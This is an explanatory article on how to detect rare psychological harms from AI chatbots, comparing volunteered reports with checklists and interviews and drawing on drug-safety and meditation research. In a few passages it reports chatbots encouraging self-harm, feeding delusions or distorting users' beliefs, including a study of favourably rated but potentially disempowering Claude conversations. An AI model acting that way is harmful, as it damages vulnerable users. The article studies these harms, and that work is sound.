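# Passive monitoring versus active inquiry for detecting rare harms from AI products

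## What is the difference between waiting for reports of harm and asking about it?

Passive monitoring means recording harms only when someone volunteers a report or the harm is noticed without anyone looking for it. Active inquiry means asking a defined group of people about harm, whether or not they have complained. Medicine has long used both, usually calling them passive and active surveillance, and they can give very different counts. Meditation researchers, for instance, heard of far more distress once they asked about it. The same choice now arises for AI companions, which companies build for an ongoing personal relationship, and for AI assistants, which they build for tasks and advice, although people also confide in them. Testing before release cannot anticipate every harm that real use brings, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should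 be a separate diagnosis, so someone has to monitor for harm afterwards.

An invented case shows how much the choice of method affects which harms are found. Nadia starts using an AI assistant in January to write job applications. By March she has a job, and most nights she talks to the assistant about her colleagues, her mother and whatever she is reading. She enjoys it. Over six months her sleep falls from seven and a half hours a night to six, she drops out of a weekly dinner with friends, and two of them stop inviting her anywhere. She blames her tiredness on the new job.

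The company's complaint log contains nothing about Nadia because she has nothing to complain about. Her conversations do pass through a classifier, an automated system that flags any conversation that appears to show signs of risk or harm. If the company built it to find suicidal talk or delusions, it probably flags none of hers. A classifier for emotional dependence might flag a few from April, but the flags would cover only what she typed on those nights, not the dinners she missed.

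The harms a survey detects depend on how its questions are worded. Nadia answers no to an open question such as "Have you had any problems?" A checklist is a set of questions that each name one possible harm, such as "Do you sleep less than you did six months ago?" and "Do you see less of your friends than you did six months ago?" She answers yes to both.

A follow-up study that measured her sleep in January and July would show the ninety minutes she lost, provided she joined at the start and did not drop out (researchers call this attrition). It would also show that she started a new job in March. Her health record has one entry, from May, which lists tiredness, poor sleep and normal blood tests. The entry does not mention chatbots because nobody at the clinic asked about them. Shaddy Saba, a clinical social worker at New York University, told Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More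 About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, that clinicians who do not ask are "flying blind".

### The terms

Nadia slept badly while she used a chatbot, which may or may not have been the cause. An adverse experience is something distressing or impairing that happens during use of a product or practice, whatever its cause. An adverse effect is an adverse experience that the product or practice caused. ICH's *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2025), the international guideline on harm reports about medicines already on sale, makes a similar distinction. It requires no causal link to the drug for an "adverse event", but at least a reasonable possibility of one for an "adverse reaction". "Adverse effect" is stricter than either because the product must have been the cause.

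Many people sleep badly whether or not they use a chatbot. The background rate is how often the same experience occurs in comparable people who did not use the product. If 12 in 100 nightly users report worse sleep over six months, and 10 in 100 comparable non-users do too, then the chatbot caused at most about 2 of the 12 cases, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. All 12 are adverse experiences, but nobody can tell which of them the chatbot caused.

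Active inquiry also takes more than a questionnaire. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted through the website of The Human Line Project, a support group for those affected. The form for relatives and friends included a detailed list of harms to tick, but this is still passive monitoring, because only people who already believed that a chatbot had done harm went looking for the form. In an example of active inquiry from the 2005 guidance on drug safety planning by the FDA, the US drug regulator, everyone who fills a prescription may get a short survey and a request for permission to make contact later. The investigators know whom they asked, and can learn from a "no". When a lawsuit or news story prompts more people to come forward, ICH still classes their accounts as spontaneous reports, meaning that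 people gave them without being asked.

Classifier flags fit neither category well. A company can run a classifier over every conversation, which gives it the coverage of a survey that everyone answers, but it learns only what users chose to type because it asks them nothing. When a drug company searches social media posts according to a plan, ICH treats any harm it finds as solicited, even though the company put no question to the people who wrote the posts. By that logic, classifier flags would belong with active inquiry. For a harm like Nadia's, the category matters less than whether anyone asks her about it. A clinician or a survey can ask how she is sleeping, while a classifier can detect a problem only if she brings it up.

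Three measures describe how well any of these methods sorts people or conversations. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that a method detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unmarked. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Precision tends to surprise people when the harm is rare. Take 100,000 users, of whom 100 have come to harm, and a method with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

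- It finds 80 of the 100 true cases.
- It wrongly marks 1% of the other 99,900 users, which makes 999 people.
- Its precision is 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%.

Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but also misses more true cases. The FDA describes the same trade-off for software that searches drug reports for warning signs. Questionnaires produce false alarms too. If one unharmed person in a hundred ticks a box by mistake, or because of one bad week, most of the positive answers in a survey about a much rarer harm will be false.

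### Discovering a harm, counting it and showing its cause

Someone who studies harm from chatbots may want to discover that a harm exists, count how often it occurs, or show that the product caused it. A method that works well for one of these tasks can be useless for another.

One detailed, credible report can be enough to make people look for a harm, even if other cases go unreported. In its guidance, the FDA credits spontaneous reports with alerting companies to rare adverse events that earlier trials had missed. Such reports can also reveal harms that nobody thought to put on a checklist. But a lack of reports doesn't show that a product is safe, and the FDA warns in the same guidance that a problem may exist even where no signal has appeared.

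Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of cases and the number of people who could have become cases. Volunteered reports capture an unknown fraction of the cases and usually provide no information about the number of people at risk. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search an OECD incident database for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in a user who had sought support. It found 8 full matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. These matches establish that such cases occur, but the increase could mean that chatbots did about ten times as much damage in 2025, that more people used them, or that more people had heard of such cases and knew where to report them. The FDA lists media attention and time since launch among the factors that affect reporting rates for drugs, and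 it says that accurate incidence cannot be calculated from reports, even when companies have encouraged doctors to submit them.

Showing that a product causes harm requires a comparison. A study that follows one group of users can measure how often a harm occurs among them, but as the FDA notes, it cannot prove an association without a second group. A survey at a single point in time also doesn't show whether the product use or the harm came first. If heavy users of AI companions are lonely, the companions may have made them lonely, or they may have started using companions because they were already lonely.

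Some study designs are better at testing whether a product causes a harm than at finding rare harms or measuring how common they are. A case-control study compares people who have suffered the harm with similar people who have not, and checks how many in each group used the product. This suits rare harms, but it yields an incidence rate only under special conditions, such as having a complete list of cases in an area. A randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use the product or go without, gives even stronger evidence of cause. But a trial of 500 people is very unlikely to include even one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

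### Why psychological harm from AI is hard to see

Someone who gets a rash the day after starting a new pill is likely to suspect the pill and report it. Much of the psychological harm that people attribute to chatbots is far less likely to be reported, for several reasons that tend to occur together.

Harm can come late and build up slowly. Among the 64 reports analysed by Morrin and colleagues that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. The first harm may have come much sooner, but the figure suggests that a four-week study could miss a good deal. The change in how people use a chatbot often has no clear starting point either. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei uses the term "relational drift" for the way people take up a chatbot for practical purposes and gradually come to talk to it about their lives. Etienne Brisson, who founded The Human Line Project, told Mills Rodrigo that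 only about 5% of the conversations in its collection that ended in delusion or psychosis had begun with someone seeking therapy. The people in that collection volunteered, so the 5% may not hold for anyone else, but it is still a reason not to look for harm only among people who use chatbots for their mental health.

Harm that builds up slowly also produces many borderline cases, such as Nadia's in April. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks companies to share anonymised data on these cases as well as on confirmed harm, including patterns of use that led to no reported harm, because they may contain early warning signs.

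Satisfaction ratings can miss harm because users may enjoy a harmful conversation while it is happening. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in conversations that a classifier had marked as potentially disempowering, roughly those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated these more favourably than conversations in general. Ratings were lower where there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had in fact been distorted, and those conversations often contained expressions of regret. The classifier marked only the potential for harm, so many of the people who clicked thumbs-up were presumably fine. But people who like a product do not complain, and any regret may come long after the rating.

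Some people do not recognise what is happening to them. Morrin and colleagues had 95 accounts from affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Loss of insight, meaning an inability to see that anything was wrong, came up more often in the second group, by 38 percentage points. The gap for social isolation was 54 points, but this may be partly because the form for relatives and friends asked about isolation by name. It had no such question about insight. The researchers suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may be unable to report it, or that relatives may write in mainly about the more severe and conspicuous cases. Both could be true. If the first is, a survey that asks only users will miss some of the worst-affected people, however well it words its questions.

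Finally, the harm may occur outside the conversation. More than half of the 185 reports described isolation, a third a broken relationship, 17% a lost job and 16% loss of sleep. These are forms of functional impairment, meaning reduced ability to work, study, sleep, keep up relationships or look after oneself, and they occur at home and at work, where the company has no data. The share of these people who lost sleep could well be higher, because the form for relatives and friends again had no question about it.

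### Why rare harms matter at this scale

A harm that strikes one user in 10,000 sounds negligible. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users, and

1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 120,000 people.

The rate is only an illustration, although OpenAI has published its own estimates for some signs of crisis, based on classifier flags. The user count is also inexact. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. According to the footnote, the company counted logins and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts could count twice. If there were actually 900 million people, the same rate would give 90,000.

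Many cases could therefore still go unnoticed. A survey of 2,000 randomly chosen users would include 0.2 of a case on average, and about four in five such surveys would include none. A survey would need about 30,000 respondents to have a 95% chance of reaching at least one affected person, and researchers would then have to distinguish that person from everyone who ticked the same box for some other reason. A doctor's clinic with 10,000 patients, all weekly users, would also see only one case on average.

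## What did meditation research find when it asked people directly?

Meditation is a good test of the two methods because its harms, like Nadia's, are psychological and easy to blame on something else. It is also popular, and the share of American adults who had meditated in the past year tripled between 2012 and 2017. For a long time, researchers measured its benefits and mostly relied on participants to mention any problems.

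### What researchers heard when they did not ask

Most meditation studies have not looked for harm. *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample* (Goldberg, Lam and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 review by Wong and colleagues, which found that more than 80% of randomised trials of mindfulness programmes made no statement about adverse effects. *The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 75% of meditation studies do not actively assess harm. Brown University's *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful* cites a review of nearly 7,000 studies, of which fewer than 1% had measured it. The figures differ widely, presumably because the reviewers counted different kinds of study.

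In the trials that reported on harm, Wong's review and an earlier analysis by Kuyken and colleagues found serious adverse events, meaning life-threatening ones, in 2% of participants or fewer, and people in the comparison groups had them about as often. But regulators may not require trials to assess milder harms, and Goldberg and colleagues note that trials almost never reported them.

Farias, Maraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Adverse Events in Meditation Practices and Meditation-Based Therapies*, reviewed the studies that gave a figure and found an overall adverse event rate of 8.3%. That average combines 3.7% in experimental studies, such as randomised trials, with 33.2% in observational ones, such as surveys. Both figures are open to bias. Trials often relied on participants to report problems without being asked, which lowers the rate. Surveys can attract people who had a bad experience,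 which raises it, and one well-known survey deliberately recruited such people.

According to Willoughby Britton, a psychiatry professor at Brown University who also teaches mindfulness, so little harm came to light because teachers typically ask the whole class whether anyone had challenges with their practice that week, and people tend not to answer in front of the group. Some feel ashamed, and some want to please the instructor. Those who do complain may hear that their distress is a sign that the practice is working. Teachers then take the silence as good news, and Britton told Brown University that their wish to help can become "a kind of blindness". The people with the worst experiences may seek help elsewhere. Many who come to Cheetah House, an organisation that supports meditators in difficulty, feel "very betrayed that no one told them this could happen", Britton told The Brown Daily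 Herald (2021).

### From interviews to a checklist

To write a checklist, researchers first need some idea of which harms to include. Lindahl and colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators at length, all of whom had run into serious difficulty, and sorted their accounts into 59 types of experience, including pain, sleep problems, hallucinations, loss of motivation and a changed sense of self. Of the 60, 73% had suffered moderate to severe impairment in at least one area of life, and 17% reported suicidality.

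The researchers chose only people for whom meditation had gone badly, so these percentages don't show how often it does, as Baer, Crane and colleagues point out in *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* (2019). The group was also unusual in that six in ten were meditation teachers, 72% had trouble that began during or soon after a retreat, and none had taken one of the standard mindfulness courses that clinics offer.

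In 2018, Britton's group published a short questionnaire, the Meditation-Related Adverse Effects Scale, with items drawn from these interviews and others, more than 150 in all. It lists the ten experiences that had interfered most with the lives of people on mindfulness courses, including anxiety, difficulty sleeping and feeling cut off from other people. People can describe anything else in an eleventh item.

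### Asking 44 questions instead of one

Britton, Lindahl and colleagues used a much longer list in *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs* (2021). They studied 96 people who had taken one of three versions of an eight-week course of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which combines meditation with techniques from talking therapy. Most were middle-aged women hoping to manage mild to severe anxiety, depression or stress.

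After the course, a researcher who had no part in the treatment interviewed each of them about 44 specific experiences. For each one, the interviewer asked whether it had happened, whether the participant connected it with meditation, how long it had lasted, whether it had felt pleasant or unpleasant, and what effect it had had on the person's life. These answers let Britton and colleagues report harm at several levels of severity:

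- 83% had at least one side effect of meditation, which could be pleasant, neutral or unpleasant.
- 58% had at least one that was unpleasant.
- 37% had at least one that interfered with their functioning.
- Between 6% and 14% had what the researchers call lasting bad effects. The 6% are people whose functioning suffered for more than a month.

The 6% is six people out of 96, which is consistent with a real rate anywhere from about 3% to 13%. Britton and colleagues judge the overall rates similar to those for other psychological treatments. Many participants who reported adverse effects also became less depressed.

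The participants also answered one open question, which asked whether they had had any "unexpected, unpleasant, adverse or challenging experiences" as a result of meditating, during the course or after it. The wording was broad and someone other than the teacher was asking, but the answers still underestimated the true rate by 70%, according to Brown University's account. If the "true rate" is the 58% who had an unpleasant side effect, only about 17% of participants reported one in response to the open question.

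Later researchers have sometimes understated what this finding implies. *Development and Validation of the Inventory of Meditation Experiences (IME)* (2024) cites it and suggests that estimates from single questions should be 60–70% higher, but a figure that is 70% too low has to be more than tripled to correct it. The interview was the best measure anyone had, but it may not give the true rate either, because it depends on people's own judgement that meditation was responsible. Researchers still dispute whether ordinary stress would have produced many of the same experiences anyway, as *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* describes.

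### Two surveys of the American public

A course for stressed adults may not be typical of how people meditate, so Goldberg and colleagues tried to reach a broader group. Through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, they recruited 953 American adults who matched the population by age, gender and race. The first questionnaire covered little more than their background and whether they had ever tried meditation, "even just once". Of the 470 who had, 434 completed a second questionnaire about their experiences with it.

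In that second questionnaire, 32.3% of people (140) agreed that they had had "challenging, difficult, or distressing experiences" because of meditation. When the researchers named specific experiences, using the short scale from 2018, 50.0% (217) ticked at least one. At least 77 people therefore ticked a named problem without having agreed to the general statement. The most common problems were anxiety (27.0%), reliving a past trauma (25.8%) and emotional sensitivity (22.8%). Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that about a quarter of people would report adverse effects.

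In *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*, Van Dam, Targett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 886 American meditators and measured harm in several ways. On a single general item, 31.4% reported a challenging, difficult or distressing experience. On a slightly reworded version of the scale that Goldberg and colleagues had used, 78.3% endorsed at least one item. The team also developed the Inventory of Meditation Experiences, on which people separately rated how strong and how pleasant each experience had been. By that measure, 58.4% had had an adverse effect. Unusual experiences were reported by 96.6%, but these include an "incredible sense of bliss" (Scimex, *Greater awareness on risks and benefits of meditation needed*), which few people would call harm.

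| Study | Who took part | One general question | Named experiences | Impaired functioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britton and colleagues | 96 people on eight-week courses | 70% below the true rate | 58% | 37% |
| Goldberg and colleagues | 434 adults who had ever tried meditation | 32.3% | 50.0% | 10.6% |
| Van Dam and colleagues | 886 meditators, from beginners to experts | 31.4% | 58.4% or 78.3%, depending on the list | 9.1% |

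The general question gave almost the same rate in both surveys, and other surveys that asked a single question about unpleasant or unwanted experiences found rates between 22% and 32%. This agreement doesn't show that the real figure is about 30%, because checklists produced higher rates. Goldberg's general question gave a rate 35% lower than the checklist that the same people filled in, and Van Dam's gave a rate 46% lower than one list and 60% lower than the other. Britton and colleagues found a 70% shortfall against a 44-item interview, and there's no reason to expect the same shortfall with a different list.

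Nicholas Van Dam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, thinks general questions can miss adverse effects because people often don't know whether an experience counts as adverse, so they may not mention it (*Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*, Association for Psychological Science). A checklist names specific experiences, so people like Nadia don't have to decide which ones count.

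Different checklists also produced different rates, with 50.0% in Goldberg's survey and 78.3% in Van Dam's on nearly the same scale. Three differences between the surveys probably contributed. Van Dam's team split some of the double-barrelled items, so there were 14 instead of ten, and each extra item gave people another chance to say yes. The team also counted any experience that was at least "slight". Goldberg's checklist went straight from "never" to "a few days to 1 week", so a person who had felt anxious for an afternoon had no accurate answer and may have chosen "never".

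The participants also differed in experience. About 60% of Goldberg's had meditated for 100 hours or less in their lives. Van Dam's team set quotas to balance beginners with people who had done hundreds or thousands of hours, so their sample matches American meditators more closely on age, gender and race than on experience. In Goldberg's survey, people with more hours of practice reported slightly more adverse effects. More meditation may do more harm, or people with more hours may simply have had longer for something to go wrong.

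Both surveys also relied on memory. Goldberg's participants had first tried meditation 14 years earlier on average, and a panic attack from that long ago is easy to forget or to remember as worse than it was. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, a plan for a study that will follow meditators over time, cites this problem as one reason not to rely on one-off surveys.

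### How much of it was serious?

Impairment was much less common than rates of 50% or 78% might suggest. In Goldberg's survey, 10.6% said a difficult experience had impaired their ability to function. Most of them (7.1% of the whole sample) described it as "somewhat" impairing, and one person out of 434 said "severely". Impairment lasted a month or longer for five people (1.2%).

On the checklist, 10.4% of respondents had at least one symptom that lasted a month or more, nearly nine times as many as reported impairment for that long. Some people evidently live with anxiety or poor sleep for months and still manage their jobs and families. Asking only how long symptoms lasted would have made the problem look much worse, while asking only about lasting impairment would have missed about 40 people with persistent symptoms.

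The wording may also have lowered the reported rate of impairment. Goldberg and colleagues asked whether people's "challenging, difficult, or distressing experiences" had impaired them, but a question using that same general phrase had already missed at least 77 people. Someone who did not think of their sleeplessness as a challenging meditation experience had little reason to mention it. Britton's interviewer asked how each of the 44 experiences affected functioning and found impairment in 37% of participants, compared with 10.6% and 9.1% in the two surveys. Part of that gap must come from the participants, many of whom started the course anxious or depressed, and from the intensity of an eight-week programme. None of the three studies reports asking the same people about impairment both ways, so we can only guess how much the wording contributed.

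### People who felt harmed and people who got worse

Giving everyone a standard symptom questionnaire before and after a course, and treating worse scores as a sign of possible harm, is no substitute for asking about harm directly. Two small groups that took an eight-week mindfulness course, 84 schoolteachers and 74 University of Oxford students, show why. Goldberg and colleagues note that around 70% of the participants in these groups had unpleasant experiences, although most found them no more than somewhat upsetting.

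The researchers then asked how harmful the course had been, defining harm as being "worse off, in any way" than if one had not taken it. They also compared symptom scores from before and after the course to find people whose scores had risen by more than the questionnaire's margin of error. For the teachers, that meant a rise of at least five points on a 27-point depression scale or four points on a 21-point anxiety scale. The students had to worsen by at least eight points on a 40-point scale of general distress, and those who did had also moved into the range clinicians consider significant.

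| Group | Said the course harmed them | Symptom scores worsened | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 teachers, after the course | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 74 students, after the course | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 60 of the students, six weeks later | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The two methods gave broadly similar rates in each group, but they found mostly different people, with only one person appearing in both columns. If the measures were unrelated, chance would produce an overlap of about 0.6 people across the three rows, which is roughly what we see. The numbers are too small to rule out a weak connection, but they make it unlikely that either measure can stand in for the other.

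Both columns contain doubtful cases. Of the three teachers who rated the course somewhat harmful, one added that calling it harmful "may be a bit drastic" and another wrote that the difficulties were not harmful at all. Among those whose scores got worse, one was coping with illness in the family and thought the course had helped. A symptom score covers only the symptoms on the form, so a person might get worse in some other way without their score changing.

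The table may omit some people who had a bad time. Nineteen of the 105 teachers assigned to the course never completed the final questionnaires, and 14 of them had attended fewer than half the sessions. Most gave practical reasons for withdrawing or couldn't continue with the study, and only one said they hadn't enjoyed the training. But the table would miss anyone who left because of harm and preferred not to say so. Among the students, only 86 of the 296 who took a course had agreed to join the study.

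### Harm that does not feel bad

Another reason distress is an unreliable guide to harm is that dissociation, a feeling of being detached from oneself, one's emotions or one's surroundings, is not always unpleasant. For someone with intense anxiety, it can be a relief. In Britton's study, however, people who reported dissociation tended to have more significant and longer-lasting impairment. So did people with signs of hyperarousal, such as feeling overstimulated or unable to calm down, but they were likely to notice that something was wrong.

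Meditation training can make dissociation even harder to spot. Teachers often encourage students to accept an experience and stop treating it as a problem, but Britton argues that this does not work for dissociation. A student who follows the advice may honestly report feeling calm while losing interest in friends or work.

This finding rests on very few people, since 6% to 14% of 96 is only about six to 13. It would take a bigger study to show how well dissociation predicts lasting trouble, but the possibility matters for how researchers define harm. The Inventory of Meditation Experiences lets researchers record whether an experience was pleasant, which is useful when people feel differently about the same thing. Reliving a trauma, for example, may help one person and destabilise another. However, if researchers count only unpleasant experiences as adverse, they will miss a person who found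 dissociation soothing but stopped functioning normally because of it.

Asking people whether they are happy with the practice does not solve the problem either. In Goldberg's survey, 88.7% of all participants were glad they had meditated, as were 87.9% of those who had reported a difficult experience on the general item. People in the second group may well have been right to be glad, since a practice can help someone overall and still cause a bad month. But looking for people with adverse effects among the dissatisfied meditators would have worked little better than picking participants at random.

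### How to ask

Britton and colleagues drew on 24 sets of guidance about monitoring harm. They recommend that an interviewer who is not the teacher see each participant alone and work through a list of questions. For example, the interviewer asks whether the participant has had trouble sleeping since the course began. If so, the interviewer asks whether the participant thinks meditation had anything to do with it, how long it went on, how unpleasant it was, and whether it affected their work or relationships.

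The evidence is strongest for naming specific harms, because in all three studies the same people answered both kinds of question and reported much more when given a list. An open question is still worth including. In Goldberg's survey, 5.8% of respondents used the "other" item to report a symptom not among the ten listed, and researchers can use these answers to decide what to add next time.

There is less direct evidence that it helps to ask in private and without the teacher involved. According to Brown University's account, earlier research found that both encourage honest answers. This is plausible, but Britton's study did not compare interviews by teachers with interviews by outsiders. Goldberg and colleagues found almost no relationship between wanting to make a good impression and reporting less harm. However, their participants filled in an online form for strangers, and very few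 scored high on impression management, so the result is little evidence of what a student would admit to a teacher face to face.

Recording duration and impairment separately from unpleasantness takes only a few extra questions per item. Without those questions, nobody could tell the 58% in Britton's study who had an unpleasant side effect from the 6% whose lives it disrupted for over a month. Separate answers also let other researchers apply their own definition of harm to the same data. Someone designing a survey about an AI companion could ask about a user's sleep in the same way.

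Whom researchers ask matters just as much. Earlier surveys had mostly reached people who were still meditating, so they were likely to miss anyone who had quit because of a bad experience. Goldberg and colleagues included everyone who had tried meditation even once, and about a third of their participants had not meditated in the past 30 days.

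## When asking turns up more harm, is the extra harm real?

Meditators reported far more problems when researchers asked about specific ones. They may actually have had the extra problems they reported, even if meditation caused none of them.

Drug researchers have argued about how to ask people about harms since at least the 1960s. Their advantage over people who study meditation or chatbots is that they can give someone a placebo pill.

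### Fifty-three questions for men on a placebo

Bent and colleagues (2006) studied 214 men with enlarged prostates who had joined a trial of saw palmetto, a herbal remedy. Every man took a placebo for a month before the main trial began. The researchers then randomly assigned the men to three groups, according to the study's trial register entry, UCSF's *Questioning patients about adverse medical events*. Two groups got open questions with different wording, and the third got a 53-item checklist.

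Among the men who answered an open question, 14% reported a problem, compared with 77% of those who went through the checklist. The trial had assigned the men to groups at random, so the checklist group was unlikely to be much sicker than the others. It had not yet given them any saw palmetto, so none of their complaints could be an adverse effect of it.

Many of the complaints were presumably aches and poor sleep that men with a prostate condition would have had anyway. Others may have been nocebo effects, which are bad effects caused by expecting them. A man who thinks he may be taking an active drug might notice a headache he would otherwise have ignored, or get one from worrying. The study can't separate the two explanations because it had no group of men who took no pill.

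A long list also makes a high total almost inevitable. Suppose each of the 53 complaints affects a man independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that he ticks at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵³,

which reaches 77% when *p* is only about 2.7%. Real complaints tend to cluster in the same people, so the average would have to be somewhat higher than that, but each complaint could still be fairly uncommon. "At least one problem" is therefore a poor summary of a long checklist. The rate for each item is more useful, especially next to the rate for the same item in people who did not take the drug.

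### Thirty-three comparisons

Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*, reviewed 33 studies comparing ways of asking, including Bent's. The review was for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The studies covered conditions from migraine to malaria and differed too much to combine into one estimate. Where the reviewers could compare separate groups of people, checklists found roughly one and a half to eight times as many people with a problem as open questions did (open-to-checklist ratios of 0.64 to 0.12). Bent's ratio was 0.18, towards the larger end of these differences.

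In 25 of the 33 studies, the same people answered both an open question and a checklist. This removes differences between groups, but someone who has just answered an open question is already thinking about their health when the checklist arrives. These studies therefore show what a checklist adds to an open question better than they show what it would find alone.

There were a few exceptions to the general pattern. One study found more suicide attempts through open questions than through a rating scale. In another, people answered an open question in a diary every day and later filled in a checklist. Judged against the diary, the checklist had a sensitivity of only 33% and a precision of between 10% and 51%. The low precision may mean that people ticked things that had not happened or left things out of their diaries. The result still suggests that asking every day can matter as much as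 naming the symptom.

Some researchers have worried that a checklist leads suggestible people to report harms they didn't experience. Allen and colleagues found no evidence for this, but that is not very reassuring because none of the studies had an independent record of what participants had actually felt. If a list of possible harms makes people say yes too readily, a list of possible benefits probably does too.

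### Do open questions catch the cases that matter?

Some of the extra reports that checklists produce are certainly trivial, but others are too serious to ignore. In *Feasibility of a Virtual Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction Intervention* (2026), a pilot study of people with chronic pain, participants recorded 26 adverse events in their journals but mentioned none when the group was asked about difficulties at the start of each session. The 26 included thirst during yoga, but also flashbacks during meditation, which a teacher would surely want to know about.

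Ten of the studies in Allen's review gave the same people both an open question and a checklist, and compared the kinds of problems each method found. In six, the problems people mentioned in answer to the open question tended to be more severe or bothersome. Participants in one of the reviewers' own studies explained that the checklist had reminded them of something mild or intermittent, or made them think it was worth reporting.

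Yet checklists also turned up severe problems that open questions had missed. In a study of psychiatric drugs by Rabkin and colleagues, 61% of the problems rated severe or very severe came from the checklist. In a migraine study, 31 people (7.5%) rated a problem as severe on the checklist after leaving it out of their answer to the open question.

These findings are compatible because checklists produce so many more reports. In a study of children by Greenhill and colleagues, 31% of the problems that clinicians heard about by asking a general question led to some clinical action, compared with 15% of those that came up when they went through the body system by system. But the longer review still found 19 of the 37 problems that the clinicians judged clinically relevant.

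Even a checklist can miss problems that people find embarrassing. Monteiro and colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients whose medication had caused sexual problems and found that 36% had not disclosed them on an earlier checklist. Some had been secretly cutting their dose. People ashamed of their attachment to an AI companion might be just as reluctant to report it on a checklist, although nobody can infer the size of that effect from a drug study.

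### Do the extra reports help to identify drug effects?

A trial that gives some people a drug and others a placebo can test whether any of the extra reports are drug effects. Background complaints should be equally common in both groups, so if some of the reports are drug effects, the drug group should have more reports overall.

The results in Allen's review conflict. Three studies found a significant difference between treatment groups when they used a checklist but not when they used an open question, while another found the opposite. In a single set of trials, Wernicke and colleagues found that the ratio of reports on the drug to reports on placebo suggested open questions separated the groups better, but checklists produced more statistically significant differences, nine against five. Volunteered complaints may contain less background noise, but checklists collect more reports of every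 kind, which makes a real difference easier to detect.

In Rabkin's study, problems reported in response to the open question led clinicians to change a patient's care about as often as problems from the checklist (13% and 11%). The changes that followed the open question were more drastic, such as stopping the drug, and the problems behind those changes all occurred in people taking a drug, not a placebo. This is some evidence that volunteered complaints may deserve a closer look than checklist answers when someone is trying to discover a new harm.

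### People who blamed the app but barely meditated

Nobody can make a placebo meditation that looks and feels exactly like the real thing. Polina Beloborodova and colleagues tried a rougher comparison in *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*. They studied two groups of distressed Americans who used the Healthy Minds Program, an app with guided meditations and short podcast-style lessons.

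| | 315 students, two weeks | 396 adults, four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a general statement about adverse experiences | 27.9% | 10.1% |
| Ticked at least one named experience | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| Reported impaired functioning | 6.7% | 3.0% |

The general statement differed between the two groups. The students rated how often meditating had led to "challenging, difficult, or distressing experiences". For the adults, the researchers dropped "challenging" and "difficult", since learning almost anything can be both, and asked about distress that seemed to come from the app. The adults were also less anxious to begin with, so the wording probably explains only part of the drop from 27.9% to 10.1%.

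The researchers also asked the adults how each named experience had felt. Of the 166 who had ticked at least one, only 73 rated any of them as distressing. People mostly rated greater sensitivity to sound, for example, as positive. Counting only those 73 people lowers the checklist rate from 41.9% to about 18%, so much of what the checklist collected was not harm. But 73 is still nearly twice the 40 people who had agreed with the general statement about distressing experiences, so the checklist also found distress that the general question had missed.

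The adults' payment did not depend on how much they used the app, and some hardly meditated. Sixteen listened only to lessons, and another 31 completed just one introductory meditation of about five minutes. These 47 people reported adverse experiences at a similar rate to the 349 who meditated more. Beloborodova and colleagues conclude that meditation did not cause the experiences.

That conclusion is too strong for a group of 47. The two groups differed by roughly four percentage points on the checklist, but with groups of these sizes, sampling error alone could move the difference by about 15 points either way. The general statement is even less informative, because at a rate of 10% it would apply to only about five people in the smaller group. If meditating had doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, the study would probably have missed it.

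The researchers also didn't assign people to skip the meditations. Someone who found the first five minutes unbearable and never tried again would count among the 47, and so would someone too depressed to keep going. Either would raise the rate in the group that supposedly had no exposure. Everyone in that group had also used the app, so the comparison can't reveal distress caused by the lessons. A quarter of the adults who enrolled never completed the final questions about adverse experiences. If all of them had bad experiences, the 10.1% would become 32.8%.

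In the comparison, some people blamed a meditation programme for their distress after meditating for five minutes or not at all, so a person's belief that the programme caused their distress isn't enough to show that meditation did. We can't extend this finding to intensive practice, because the adults meditated for an average of only 1.27 hours over the four weeks.

### Comparing a course with a waiting list

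Random assignment removes the problem of people choosing whether to meditate. Beloborodova and colleagues describe three trials, with between 343 and 2,315 participants, that randomly assigned people to a digital meditation programme or a waiting list. In all three, depression or anxiety was less likely to get worse in people who received the programme. People's moods go up and down anyway, so the waiting list gives some idea of how many would have deteriorated without meditating. However, the trials were not designed to ask about distressing experiences, and people whose symptom scores get worse are often not the people who feel harmed.

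*Prevalence of harm in mindfulness-based stress reduction* (Hirshberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar comparison for the best-known eight-week mindfulness course. The researchers had before-and-after scores from 2,155 people who took the course at a community health clinic, and scores from three randomised trials in which 156 people took it with the same clinic's teachers and 118 waited. They measured harm in several ways, such as any rise in symptoms, a rise of more than 35%, and a clinically significant decline. None of these was more common after the course than on the waiting list, and several were less common in the clinic group, where 3.6% of people had a clinically significant decline.

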